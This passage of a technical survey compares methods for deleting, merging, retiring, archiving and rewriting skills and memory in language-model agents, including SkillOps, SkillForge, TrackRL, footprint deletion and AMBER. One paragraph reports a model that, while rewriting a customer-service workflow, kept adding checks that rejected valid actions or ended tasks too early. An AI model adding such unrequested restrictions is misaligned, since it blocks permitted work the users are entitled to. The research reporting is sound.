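Merging keeps the most useful of several equivalent skills. Repair restores missing files from another copy of the skill, if there is one. SkillOps retires a skill only if its utility is low and a duplicate exists. This condition is much like Soar's requirement that deleted knowledge be recoverable. Nearly all these steps follow fixed rules, so maintaining a library takes at most nine calls to a language model and costs well under a cent.

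As a complete agent with 200 skills, SkillOps solved 79.5 percent of tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household. The best of five other agents, which uses a language model to rank the skills and plan with the best ones, solved 70.6 percent. In a separate test, Song and colleagues gave such a planner the same structured task details that SkillOps received, and it also solved 79.5 percent. Without those details, SkillOps solved 77.3 percent and the planner 70.8 percent. SkillOps's lead therefore comes partly from the task details and partly from its own planner.

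Song and colleagues tested maintenance on its own by giving seven other agents the library as it was before and after maintenance. Success rates rose by 0 to 2.9 percentage points, averaging about 1.3. The agents that simply searched the library gained 1.0 to 2.9 points. With 185 tasks and three libraries, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The SkillOps experiments that removed parts of the system don't give a reliable estimate of how much retiring skills helps. With 200 skills, removing the retire action lowered success from 79.5 to 73.2 percent, but in a reported maintenance pass on a library of that size, SkillOps merged 15 skills and retired none. Removing only the repair action lowered success to 55.9 percent, while removing all library maintenance lowered it only to 71.9 percent. The planner can also repair skills during a task, which might explain the larger drop.

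SkillOps removes far more from large libraries, cutting one from 2,000 skills to 749 by merging 1,209 and retiring 42. But Song and colleagues had built that library from only 229 original skills by adding exact copies and 1,000 deliberately damaged versions. Finding identical copies is much easier than deciding whether two independently written skills do the same job.

The SkillOps paper does not compare its method with random deletion. In the library of 2,000 skills, each original skill had on average more than four intact copies, counting itself. If those copies were spread evenly, deleting 1,251 skills at random would still leave at least one intact copy of about 87 percent of the originals. The same kind of redundancy made random deletion work in FUNES. SkillOps should do better than random deletion, but by how much is unknown.

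They also did not run the agents without a library, which is a more serious omission. The skills came from SkillsBench, whose tasks include software engineering and natural science, so few of them seem likely to help with a task like moving a mug. SkillOps scored 79.5 percent with each of three different samples of 200 skills, which also suggests that the choice of skills mattered little. Without a no-library test, the gain from maintenance might only mean that tidying a library of mostly irrelevant skills makes it less harmful.

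Clutter did not always hurt performance. In one set of tests, where the agents received the structured task details, the language-model planner's score rose from 70.6 to 80.4 percent as its library grew from 200 to 2,000 skills, half of them damaged.

### SkillForge

SkillForge, by Ge and colleagues, manages a skill library while reinforcement learning trains the model that uses it, so a skill that helps early in training can become harmful as the model improves. SkillForge moves each skill among four states according to its success-rate score, called fitness.

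| State | How a skill gets there |
|---|---|
| Trial | SkillForge has just added it |
| Active | The agent has retrieved it 10 times, or its fitness fell below 0.5 after it was stable |
| Stable | It was active, with a fitness of at least 0.7 after 30 uses |
| Retired | It was active, with a fitness below 0.4 after 20 uses (50 for an original skill) |

Every ten training steps, SkillForge retires up to three skills. It also uses a separate language model, Kimi-K2.5, to rewrite up to five active skills with fitness between 0.4 and 0.7, based on examples of recent failures. Each rewritten version enters the library as a trial skill alongside the old one. If the library exceeds a fixed size, SkillForge removes the active skills with the lowest fitness.

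In one SkillForge example, the original skill was to pick up a target object as soon as the agent saw it. One rewrite added a check that the object was now in the agent's inventory, and that version became stable. Another rewrite put fetching the object before looking for a desk lamp, which fails when the agent has to find the lamp first. That version's fitness fell to 0.24, and SkillForge retired it.

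The fitness score covers a skill's whole history, so it changes slowly. A skill with 21 successes in 30 uses has a fitness of 0.7 and would have to fail 23 times in a row before its fitness fell below 0.4. Ge and colleagues tried a score that gave recent episodes more weight, but average success over three benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. Such a score detects a change sooner, but also penalizes a good skill after a run of hard tasks.

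Across the main and additional training runs, 57 percent of retired skills had once been stable. Two annotators examined 318 retirements and judged that three-quarters of the skills had imposed too rigid an order of steps, while only 3 percent were skills the model no longer needed. The annotators agreed only moderately at first and settled their disagreements by discussion, so their proportions are approximate.

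The table compares SkillForge with versions of itself that each lacked one part, and with SkillRL, an earlier system that supplied SkillForge's starting skills. The figures are success rates in percent for ALFWorld and online shopping (WebShop), and accuracy for answering questions with a search tool.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SkillForge | 92.4 | 78.4 | 48.7 |
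| No retirement or size limit | 91.4 | 75.9 | 47.9 |
| No rewriting | 91.8 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| No filter before training | 90.7 | 74.9 | 47.5 |
| None of these | 89.8 | 72.6 | 46.3 |
| SkillRL | 89.9 | 72.7 | 46.8 |
| SkillRL with as many rewrites | 90.3 | 74.2 | 47.0 |

Retirement and the size limit together added 0.8 to 2.5 points. The filter before training added more, although it removed at most a few skills. Ge and colleagues think the filter helped mainly by improving the examples they first trained the model on. The last two rows show that extra rewrites alone explain only a small part of SkillForge's lead over SkillRL.

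In the main runs on the three benchmarks, SkillForge started with 151 skills and added 213 rewrites. It retired 84 skills, 83 of them rewrites, so retirement mostly removed bad skills that the system itself had recently added. Without rewriting, it rarely retired anything. A stricter test before adding each rewrite might have prevented much of the same harm, though that test would have had less evidence to go on.

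These results come from one training run per version. On ALFWorld, which had 130 test tasks, the 1.0-point benefit of retirement amounts to little more than one task. The question-answering test used more than 51,000 questions, so the choice of questions matters less there, but a second training run could still have turned out differently. A full set of runs on the three benchmarks took about 7,300 hours of processing on Nvidia's H200 chips, so repeating the experiment is expensive.

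Ge and colleagues checked one weakness of the fitness score, which is that all the skills retrieved in an episode share the credit. They calculated each skill's contribution separately by comparing groups of retrieved skills with and without it. The two methods led to the same retirement decision for 269 of 290 skills, and average success was almost identical, so sharing credit seems to have done little harm in this system.

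The closest comparison without a skill library is a model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning. It scored 77.6 percent on ALFWorld and 66.1 percent on WebShop, about 15 and 12 points below SkillForge. The complete method is therefore probably useful, but some of the gap may come from SkillForge's additional training on successful runs before reinforcement learning. Testing the finished SkillForge model with its skills removed would show more clearly how much it still depends on them.

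The researchers did not compare retirement with random deletion, so its benefit could come partly from the agent retrieving its six skills from a smaller pool. Success on ALFWorld stayed between 91.0 and 92.4 percent for retirement thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6, which suggests that the exact rule matters little. Deleting the same number of rewrites at random, at the same points in training, would test whether fitness identifies the right skills to delete.

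## What deletion and rewriting can destroy

A SAT solver can safely delete nine-tenths of the clauses it learns because it can derive them again. If the expense agent deletes its note to file visa fees under "travel documents", it can't derive that rule again, because nothing else it knows implies it. The agent will get visa claims wrong until it relearns the rule from a rejection.

Deleting learned knowledge makes a system slower if it can re-derive that knowledge, and less competent if it can't. Under a time limit, being slower can also make it less competent.

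### The swamping problem

Case-based systems are especially prone to this loss because they solve new problems by adapting old solutions. A larger library is more likely to hold a close match, which needs less adaptation, but it takes longer to search. Suppose comparing a problem with one stored case takes a millisecond. Growing from 1,000 cases to 10,000 adds nine seconds to every search. If the closer matches save only two seconds of adaptation, each problem takes seven seconds longer to solve.

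This form of the utility problem is called the swamping problem. Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, argue that parallel hardware would delay it but not eliminate it. An index that limits each search to a small part of the library also helps, but it may exclude the one case the system needs.

Deleting the cases with the lowest utility, as PRODIGY did with its control rules, can leave a pure case-based system unable to solve some problems. PRODIGY and Soar can still solve a problem from first principles when a learned rule is gone, but a pure case-based system has only its cases. Minton's formula also depends on how often an element applies, so a case that solves one rare kind of problem gets a low score even if no other case can solve it.

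### Four kinds of case

Smyth and Keane use two sets to work out what a deletion would cost. The coverage of a case is the set of problems that the system can solve by adapting it. The reachability of a problem is the set of cases that the system can adapt to solve it. Nobody can list every problem a system might meet, so they treat the stored cases as a sample. For a case *c* in a library *C*,

Coverage(*c*) = {*c*′ in *C* : the system can adapt *c* to solve the problem in *c*′}

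Reachable(*c*) = {*c*′ in *C* : the system can adapt *c*′ to solve the problem in *c*}.

A case is pivotal if no other case can solve its problem. It is auxiliary if another case can solve every problem it can, and others too. Support cases come in groups that cover the same problems, so the system needs only one from each group. A spanning case links regions that other cases already cover, and becomes necessary only if the system deletes some of those cases.

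Suppose a system holds six old repair jobs, A to F. It may be able to adapt an old repair only by leaving steps out, since that is easier than inventing missing ones.

| Case | Problems it can solve | Other cases that can solve its problem | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C | None | Pivotal |
| B | B | A | Auxiliary |
| C | C, D | A | Spanning |
| D | D, E | C, E | Support |
| E | D, E | D | Support |
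| F | F | None | Pivotal |

The system can delete B, C and either D or E, and the three remaining cases will still solve all six problems. Deleting either A or F would leave a problem that no other case can solve. If the system deleted both D and E, C could still solve D's problem, but no case could solve E's. A rule that deletes the least-used cases first might well start by deleting F, if that kind of repair comes up once a year.

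Smyth and Keane's policy, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases from the largest group, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases last. A variant uses Minton's formula to choose among cases of the same kind.

A system that uses its stored cases as the sample of problems can delete cases it still needs. Suppose it deletes E, which is safe, and then recalculates every coverage from the five remaining cases. E's problem is no longer in the sample, so D now seems to solve only its own problem, which C can also solve. D therefore looks auxiliary, and the system deletes it. C then looks auxiliary because A can solve its problem, so the system deletes C too. Each of the three deletions looked safe, but the system can no longer solve D's problem or E's.

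Smyth and Keane's method moves the last remaining member of a support group to a better-protected category instead of doing the full recalculation, which would take too long. A system could also keep short descriptions of the deleted problems and check that it can still solve them.

### Testing footprint deletion

Smyth and Keane compared four deletion policies on a system that values houses. The system started with 50 cases, which could solve all 160 test problems, and had room for 75. It stored new cases as it worked through the problems, and once full, it had to delete one before adding another. Both versions of footprint deletion kept competence at 100 percent. Random deletion ended at 86 percent, and deletion by Minton's formula at 80 percent.

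The system had enough room to avoid these losses. Its original library contained 20 pivotal cases, 5 auxiliary cases, and 25 support cases in seven groups. The 20 pivotal cases and one case from each support group, 27 in all, could solve every problem that the full library could. The limit left room for 48 more, but random and utility-based deletion still removed cases that the system needed. When Smyth and Keane lowered the limit to just over 25 cases, footprint deletion kept about 90 percent of the original competence, and the other two policies kept about 60 percent.

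This was one small system, and the method works only if the stored cases are typical of future problems. A case with no neighbours counts as pivotal even if nobody will ever ask about that kind of house again. Zhu and Yang (1999), in *Remembering to Add*, build a library by choosing which cases to add instead of which to delete. They guarantee coverage within a fixed bound of the best possible, but the accuracy of any coverage estimate still depends on how well the sample of problems represents future ones.

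### Losing old skills after a change of subject

A language-model agent falls somewhere between PRODIGY and a pure case-based system. The model can often manage without a deleted skill, but it can't work out facts specific to one company or website.

In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents build a library of up to 30 skills while practising algebra, then geometry, then number theory, with 500 problems in each subject. When the library was full, the system deleted the skills the agents used least. The agents had little use for their geometry skills during the number theory stage, so new skills gradually replaced them.

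In a second version, the system merged related skills to make room and protected useful older skills from deletion. The table gives accuracy in percent after all three stages.

| Model | How the library made room | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Deleting the least-used skills | 84.3 | 58.9 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | Merging and protection | 85.9 | 59.3 | 87.8 |
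| GPT-4o mini | Deleting the least-used skills | 82.6 | 50.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | Merging and protection | 84.4 | 51.1 | 76.1 |

Merging and protection recovered only 0.4 percentage points in geometry, which is four problems or fewer, since each subject had at most 1,000 test problems. The largest gains were in number theory, which the agents had just practised and had no reason to have forgotten, so the second version may simply have produced a slightly better library overall.

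The model may not have needed many of the lost skills. One geometry skill in the study was to find the area of a polygon by dividing it into triangles and adding up their areas, which a model would probably think of anyway. Losing the expense agent's December budget code would be more serious, because the agent could not work it out by reasoning.

These scores compare two libraries after the change of subject, so they don't measure the total loss. Yu and colleagues measured that in a separate experiment. Agents kept notes on how to solve problems in three areas of mathematics, then added notes on geometry. Average accuracy on the three old areas fell from 83.9 percent to 81.6 percent after the geometry stage. When the system protected notes that had repeatedly proved reliable, accuracy was 83.3 percent. The drop without protection is about 28 answers in 1,200, so chance could explain much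 of it.

### Protecting new skills

A new skill is also at risk, because it has been tested in only a few runs. Suppose a skill raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 percent. After three runs with the skill and three without it, the skill will look harmful about a quarter of the time.

*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents TrackRL, which protects every new skill from deletion until there is enough evidence to evaluate it. Like SkillForge, TrackRL manages a library while reinforcement learning trains the model. This kind of training already runs each task several times, so TrackRL randomly includes or withholds each selected skill in each run. If a task succeeds in three of four runs with a skill and two of four without it, that task counts as a gain of 25 points. TrackRL averages these differences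 over many tasks, giving more weight to recent ones. This avoids the two weaknesses of SkillForge's score, shared credit and unequal task difficulty.

TrackRL permanently removes a skill only if enough comparisons show that its effect is negative by more than the margin of error. It retires a skill that no longer helps if the model now usually succeeds at the relevant tasks without it. If the model later starts failing at those tasks, the system can write the skill again, so retirement follows much the same principle as forgetting in Soar. When the library is too large, TrackRL evicts only adequately tested skills that show no benefit. If there are none, it lets the library exceed its limit.

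In one example, TrackRL removed a skill at training step 91, when the skill's estimated effect had reached −11 percentage points. It kept another skill, which had an estimated effect of +7 points after 310 comparisons.

On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, a model trained with TrackRL succeeded 78.1 percent of the time with its skills, compared with 58.6 percent for a model trained by the same kind of reinforcement learning without a library. Zhu and colleagues did not test TrackRL with only the shielding of new skills removed, so it is unclear how much shielding contributes. Shielding also keeps a harmful new skill in use until there is enough evidence against it.

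### Rewriting as hidden deletion

A system can lose knowledge even when nothing is deliberately deleted. Many agents keep their memory as a single text, which a model rewrites in full at each update. Anything the model leaves out is lost. If each rewrite has a 95 percent chance of preserving a particular fact, the fact has only a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 rewrites.

Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, compared an agent that rewrote its notes at every step with one, called AMBER, that added an entry at every step and could not change earlier ones. Both agents carried out tasks on websites, seeing only the current page and their own notes on the task so far. After some initial training on examples, both learned what to write by reinforcement learning that rewarded only success at the task.

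The researchers measured how long the rewriting agent's notes kept feedback about an error, such as a message that an action was not allowed.

| Step | Runs whose notes still held the feedback |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 25.6% |
| 3 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

Some of this feedback had probably served its purpose by then, but the agent also repeated its mistakes. After the first rejection of an invalid action, the rewriting agent retried it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for AMBER. It retried six or more times in 15.4 percent of cases, compared with 3.3 percent for AMBER. In one task on a map website, both agents tried to clear a text box with a command that wasn't available, and both noted the error. The rewriting agent dropped its note at the next step and used the command again six steps later.

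AMBER still repeated some rejected actions, so keeping a note does not ensure that the model acts on it. With the smaller of two models, AMBER completed 36.9 percent of tasks and the rewriting agent completed 32.8 percent. With the larger model, they completed 48.8 and 46.8 percent, a gap small enough to be chance.

Rewriting can lose less than this. When Savadikar and colleagues gave the smaller rewriting agent better training examples, which preserved facts from one version to the next, its success rate rose to 35.6 percent. But an agent that rewrites has to learn to copy everything important every time, and its reward depends only on whether the whole task succeeded.

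The same thing can happen to an agent's instructions. Yu and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite a customer-service agent's workflow after it failed at complicated tasks. The model kept adding checks, some of which rejected valid actions or ended a task too early. With GPT-5.1, the final workflow succeeded on 41.8 percent of simple tasks and 23.9 percent of complicated ones. When the model had to preserve the original workflow's main goals and safeguards, those rates were 52.8 and 33.4 percent. The difference on simple tasks is much larger than the difference protection made to the mathematics skills, although there were only 68 simple tasks.

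### Context collapse

A single rewrite can also destroy nearly everything in an agent's memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025). They describe an agent whose memory was rewritten by a model as it worked on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. At step 60 the memory was 18,282 tokens long, and accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had scored with no memory.

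Losing a useful memory should only have returned the agent to about 63.7 percent. The short text that remained may have misled it, though part of the difference could be due to chance. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often memories collapse.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, ACE, stores separate entries and counts how often each one helped or misled the agent. A model proposes new entries and ordinary code adds them, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the existing entries at each update. ACE still removes near-duplicates. Averaged over four measures on AppWorld, an agent that built its ACE memory during the test scored 56.1 percent, compared with 51.9 percent with the rewritten memory and 42.4 percent with no memory.

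Preserving entries also preserves mistakes. When ACE learned to label financial terms without seeing the right answers, accuracy fell from 70.7 percent with no memory to 67.3 percent with it. Keeping entries separate prevents accidental loss, but the system still needs a way to find the bad ones.

### Archiving instead of deleting

If deletion and rewriting are this risky, a system might keep everything. Disk space for text is cheap, so the downside of keeping everything depends mainly on how much of it the agent still reads or searches.

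Keeping every note in the context window is practical for short tasks. After 30 steps, AMBER's prompt averaged 7,400 tokens, compared with 4,000 for the rewriting agent and 90,000 for an agent that kept its full history. But AMBER's extra 3,400 tokens amount to about 110 per step, so at the same rate a 1,000-step task would add more than 100,000.

Caching makes long prompts cheaper because the provider can reuse its earlier processing of unchanged text. In one test of ACE, 91.8 percent of the input came from the cache, which cut the cost of input by 82.6 percent. Caching doesn't make a long prompt less distracting, though, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks work better with short instructions. A puzzle with a fixed strategy, for example, may need only one stored rule.

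Keeping every skill in a searchable library can also hurt performance. When Zhu and colleagues stopped TrackRL from removing or retiring skills, success on ALFWorld fell from 78.1 to 71.9 percent. When they tested the trained models without skills, the model from the standard version succeeded 72.7 percent of the time, and the model trained with the permanent library succeeded 53.1 percent of the time. They suggest that a model trained with a permanent library may come to depend on it.

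An archive avoids most of these losses because the system removes an element from ordinary searches but keeps a copy that it can restore. The element stays set aside until something prompts the agent to look for it, whereas a use filter decides again for each problem. If an archive search takes 30 seconds and the agent runs one only after failing, which happens on 5 percent of tasks, these searches add an average of 1.5 seconds per task.

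This works for a rejected visa claim because the rejection prompts the search, but it fails when the agent doesn't notice its mistake. In another of Savadikar and colleagues' examples, an agent had to list the reviewers who mentioned a product's good fingerprint resistance. It noted one name, found a second further down the page, and dropped the first when it rewrote its notes. It then answered with only the second name and had no sign that the answer was incomplete. An archived copy of the first note would have helped only if the agent had checked the archive before answering.

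Some knowledge should be deleted even from an archive. Savadikar and colleagues warn that permanent entries may contain private, outdated or malicious text, and the EU's data protection law gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have their personal data erased. Deletion is easier when entries are kept separate, because a system can find and remove an entry about one customer. It is much harder to remove the same details from a summary that a model has rewritten dozens of times.
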